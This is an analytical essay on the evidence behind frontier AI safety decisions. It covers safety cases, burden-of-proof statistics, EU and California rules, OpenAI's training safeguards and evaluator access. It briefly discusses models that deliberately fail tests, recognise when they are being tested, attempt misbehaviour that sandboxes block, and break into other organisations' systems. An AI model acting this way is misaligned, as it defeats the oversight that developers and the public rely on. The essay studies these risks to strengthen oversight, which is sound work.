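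The benefits of stricter practice are less clearly proven than its supporters might like. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue for cases that cover the whole system and its social setting, but acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, a danger that an inquiry highlighted after a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to the whole approach because he thinks that writing safety cases is bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

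The UK AI Security Institute takes a more permissive position. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They recommend writing sketches, which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and templates that developers can fill in. Writing these helps researchers find what is missing, including how to quantify confidence and how far test results generalise. Buhl, Sett and colleagues likewise considered rudimentary cases feasible in 2024, but expected cases for future systems to need research breakthroughs.

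Google DeepMind's case supports both positions. As a sketch it succeeded, since it gave other people something definite to take apart. As grounds for deploying a model across a large company, it would have been inadequate. Immature science explains only some of its gaps:

| Gap | What would close it | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold for severe harm | A decision about which harms count | Yes |
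| No description of the deployed system | A list of its tools, users and overseers | Yes |
| Overlapping awareness tasks | Tasks that test other parts of the ability | Yes |
| No check for deliberate failure | Retraining on correct answers, among other methods | Partly |
| No way to show that failure is extremely rare | Evidence that tests of behaviour cannot provide | No |

A developer that relies on a rough safety case to release a model has no good excuse for leaving the first three gaps open. It would be unreasonable to demand finished science for the last two, but the developer can state how much doubt remains and who has accepted the risk. Without that statement, readers may easily mistake a rough case for a complete one.

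The external review was also slow. One round took three months, much longer than companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. The reviewers think closer contact would have saved effort, because they could have sent the case back early to ask for the missing description of the system. A developer could also have outsiders review the threat model, the description of the deployment and the choice of tests while the model is still in training. Only the test scores, and any resulting changes to the argument, would have to wait for the finished model.

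## What evidence do developers and regulators accept?

When evidence about a model's safety is weak, the burden of proof determines whether a company can release the model. The company can go ahead if the rule requires somebody else to show that the model is dangerous, but must wait if it first has to show that the model is safe. The choice of rule matters most when the evidence comes from small or indirect studies, as it usually does for catastrophic harm.

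### One trial, two verdicts

In one of the invented trials described earlier, two of 40 people succeeded without the AI and four of 40 with it, and the largest acceptable increase was ten percentage points. If an evaluator has to prove the model is dangerous, the company releases it, because the difference is far from significant. But the company waits if the developer has to prove safety, since the upper bound on the increase is about 15 points, which exceeds the limit.

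Buhl, Sett and colleagues put the burden on developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Kaur derives the burden from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if

*P*(unsafe) × *L* ≤ *P*(safe),

which means that the odds of danger must be no higher than 1/*L*.

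To apply this to the trial, suppose that an unsafe model would raise the success rate from 5% to 15% and a safe one would leave it at 5%. Four successes in 40 are then about 1.5 times as likely with the unsafe model, so the trial slightly raises the odds of danger, even though its result was "not significant". The decision depends mostly on what the company believed beforehand:

| Chance that the model is unsafe, before the trial | After the trial | Release only if a wrong release costs at most |
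|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.7 times as much as a needless delay |
| 10% | 14% | 6 times as much |
| 1% | 1.5% | 67 times as much |

If a wrong release would do a thousand times as much harm as a delay, the developer should wait in all three cases. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is a simple way to get that result without agreeing on the numbers. When the possible harm is mild, the same burden could keep a useful model off the market for little benefit.

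A delay can also give developers time to collect more data. With 60 people in each group instead of 40, a harmless model would have about an 80% chance of passing with a ten-point margin. Developers usually lose much less by running a somewhat larger trial than by giving up the model.

The company and the public may also disagree about *L*. A company bears most of the loss from a delay, but much of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore accept weaker evidence than the public would want.

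### When a company cannot rule out danger

Companies often treat a model as dangerous, add safeguards and release it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Both need adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

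In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It relied largely on proxy tasks, such as questions about troubleshooting lab work, rather than a lab trial with novices.

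This makes sense under Kaur's rule. If safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the expected harm from a wrong release, a company that initially put the chance of danger at 10% could release the model even if an unprotected release would be 60 times as harmful as a delay, instead of six times. A precautionary rating therefore means the company doesn't have to prove that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but it does need evidence that the safeguards prevent that much of the harm.

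Precaution is more disruptive at the Critical level, because it can interrupt development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this preliminary evidence, together with the Hugging Face incident, led the company to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

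OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller training runs and tests to assess the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. The smaller runs were surrogates for the large one, so misbehaviour in them would be stronger evidence than good behaviour. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and named Astra its first Critical model a few days later, so the company's own assessment justified the precaution.

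In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons, but not its second, which concerns novel ones. If the first finding was wrong, Anthropic applied unnecessary safeguards. The second finding needs stronger evidence because, if it was wrong, the model lacks safeguards it needs. For Mythos 5.1, the outside review described earlier objected that the same kind of conclusion might rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts.

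Amazon's framework comes closest to requiring proof of danger. Gupta and colleagues count a model as giving uplift overall only if it meets three criteria in addition to the test for material uplift. These criteria cover expert-level instruction, how often the model gives technical instructions, and whether the resulting plans are likely enough to succeed. Each added criterion makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass the evaluation.

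Their advice on what to do next is much stricter. They say a developer should add protections and retest if a model shows material uplift *or* exceeds any of the other thresholds. Taken literally, this would apply to all four domains in their study, because the model exceeded the threshold for expert-level instruction in every one. A company could follow the strict rule when deciding on safeguards and still report uplift in only one domain, so readers need to know which rule a statement is based on.

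### What the law fixes and what it leaves to the company

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It comes close to asking developers for a safety case. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It must also explain its decision in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, and say under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold.

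California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

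| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company, with a safety margin | The company |
| Quality of tests | Valid and reproducible, with strong elicitation | The company describes its own methods |
| Outside testers | Required, with exceptions | The company discloses how far it involved them |
| Numerical limit on risk | None | None |
| Can a company release a model after an inconclusive trial? | Only if it can justify the risk as acceptable | Yes, if its own framework allows it |

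Neither the Code nor SB 53 would determine whether the trial with 40 people in each group was sufficient evidence. The AI Office could challenge a company under the Code for claiming to meet a ten-point margin when the trial's upper bound was 15 points. Under SB 53, the public might at least learn that the company had released the model on such evidence.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both sets of rules. It applies to released models, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade human oversight. Much of the recent trouble, including the Hugging Face incident, came from models still in testing or training.

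The Code's exception for similar models lets a company reuse an earlier assessment if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk. The earlier model must qualify as a safe reference, for instance by having gone through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. If the new model qualifies, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

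These conditions state the linking assumption between two models, and the benchmark condition is the weakest. If two models each answer about 80% of 400 questions correctly, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores is about 5.5 percentage points either way, or somewhat narrower if the models tend to get the same questions right. A difference that large may be far from negligible. A benchmark on which both models score close to 100% can't show that the new one is no more capable, because its questions are too easy to reveal a difference. The condition would work better if companies had to use benchmarks where the earlier model still got many questions wrong.

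*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and giving public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

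This is a good argument for disclosure as a first step, and Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the last step. The argument is less convincing for harms that could not be undone, because a law that gathers evidence from incidents works best when the early incidents are small.

### Safety cases before training continues

Most of these rules focus on release, but a model can also do harm during training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

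The documentation would draw on evidence about three layers of protection. For the model's training, staff and AI agents would review the training data, look for tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants set thresholds for this recognition, above which training could not go ahead. For containment, red teams would attack the sandboxes and the systems around them. For monitoring, the developer would need a system that catches a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour.

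The red teams would use checkpoints from frontier training runs, so they would have to repeat their attacks as training made the model more capable.

The most detailed rules concern who can stop a run. According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety case, independently estimate the risk, and present the findings in a dissent report. The training team would have to reply before the case went to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. If staff did not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. A newly discovered problem that might invalidate the case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

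These vetoes put the burden on the people who want to continue, since one unconvinced reviewer can stop them. But the guidelines are more specific about who reviews the evidence than about how much is enough. "High recall", for example, means the monitor catches most misbehaviour of known kinds. A monitor that caught 90% would still miss one attempt in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attempts the model makes and how much damage one could do. The reviewers are also all company employees, and having several vetoes adds little if everyone relies on the same monitoring results.

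Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's list would be a large improvement if the company carried it out in full, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wants board members and technical staff to have vetoes as well. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would improve the evidence considerably, because they are more common than successes, and a developer that records only successes could think a model was well behaved when the sandbox was blocking its attempts.

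The September guidelines covered only training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's behaviour, and more on evidence of good behaviour once the model has wider access.

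OpenAI then proposed a burden of proof for the whole industry. Under the plan, as described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed capability levels. The first level would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. In terms of Kaur's rule, a shared standard makes a delay less damaging to a developer, because its rivals have to wait too.

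OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a level. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely options. Perplexity is another way of expressing training loss, so it has the same weakness as a guide to danger. In the earlier example, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters lowers perplexity only from about 6.4 to 5.9, and we can infer little from that drop about what the larger model can do.

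InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Until companies agree on a common text and method, each would in effect be measuring its own distance from the limit.

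### What a test report should contain

OpenAI wants international standards to include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. The body could start from two existing proposals.

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers how a test relates to a threat, how the developer built and graded the test, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same tasks, and how the developer interpreted the results. Kaur's template is narrower and more statistical, with 22 fields to complete for each type of harm. It is designed for tests in which a red team found nothing.

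| Question | STREAM | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test resemble the threat? | Central | One field for the threat, one for how well the prompts cover real use |
| How many independent trials were there? | Asks for sample sizes and uncertainty | Exact counts, the unit of each trial and the correlation between trials |
| Would the test catch a dangerous model? | Through details of elicitation and human comparisons | The detection rate on a positive control and the false alarm rate |
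| How much evidence is enough? | The developer explains its interpretation | A threshold calculated from *L* and the starting odds |

The two standards complement each other. A developer could complete all of Kaur's fields for a badly chosen set of prompts. A developer could also describe a well-chosen test thoroughly under STREAM without reporting how often it detects dangerous models.

For the earlier example of 520 prompts with no failures, a completed template would give the likelihood ratio as well as the upper bound. If the harm rate of concern were 1 in 1,000, the ratio would show that the test had hardly changed the odds. When a harm is too rare to detect with any feasible number of prompts, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

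Developers do not currently meet either standard. Gupta and colleagues report that the STREAM team checked developers' model reports and found none that satisfied its criteria. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. She says the template mostly requires information that a company already has when it runs the test.

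Even with better statistics, a company could draw too broad a conclusion. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can find errors inserted by researchers into published laboratory protocols. That result is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The caution applies to evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety. A regulator that puts the burden on developers can cite such a result as a reason for more testing, but would be wrong to call it proof of uplift.

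Kaur also recommends that companies register the effect they want to detect and their decision rule before testing, and that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Registration would be especially useful for inconclusive trials, because it would stop a company from choosing the burden of proof after seeing which one its model could meet.

### Who gets to see the evidence

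Outsiders often cannot check what companies report. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives the companies credit for disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems in 2026, but points out that nobody outside the labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Some companies have since promised outside evaluators more access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful, and the answer depends on which claim the evaluators have to check:

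| Claim | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| The released model refuses harmful requests | The released model, with its final safeguards |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A helpful-only version, ample computing time and permission to retrain it |
| The model behaves well in real use | A sample of real conversations, or a way to run tests on them |
| The model did not behave well only because it recognised a test | Its written reasoning and internal activity |
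| The sandbox held during training | Complete logs that nobody could have altered |

An evaluator who can only send messages to a model can check the first claim but not the others. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness makes deeper access necessary. Apollo would benefit from such access, but testing from the outside does have these limits.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims about people losing control of AI, because those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators instead to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate over standards, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators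 had done a good job. Cotra works at METR, which carries out such investigations, but writes in a personal capacity.

Cotra's proposal and the one from Carnegie differ mainly in which step comes first. Ziosi and colleagues want governments to check what companies claim, while Cotra says the claims first have to become precise enough to check. Laws could help with both by requiring companies to state a margin, a sample size and a detection rate. A regulator can verify that a trial had 40 people in each group, but it can do little with a statement that testing "did not raise significant concerns".

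Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Detailed results of a biological trial could help an attacker, as could a description of a sandbox's weak points. Published test questions can end up in training data, after which they no longer measure much. Companies also want to protect their intellectual property, and Cotra says social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately with competitors. SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from what they publish.

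These reasons do not apply to most of what Kaur found missing. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of trials, the number of failures, the upper bound or the number of experts consulted. Companies could publish those figures and show the sensitive material only to regulators or evaluators who agree to keep it confidential.

When evaluators have confidential access, the public has to trust them, so it matters how much they can explain. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra believes a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can. An evaluator of a biological trial would have to leave out more, because the tasks and the participants' answers may themselves be dangerous.
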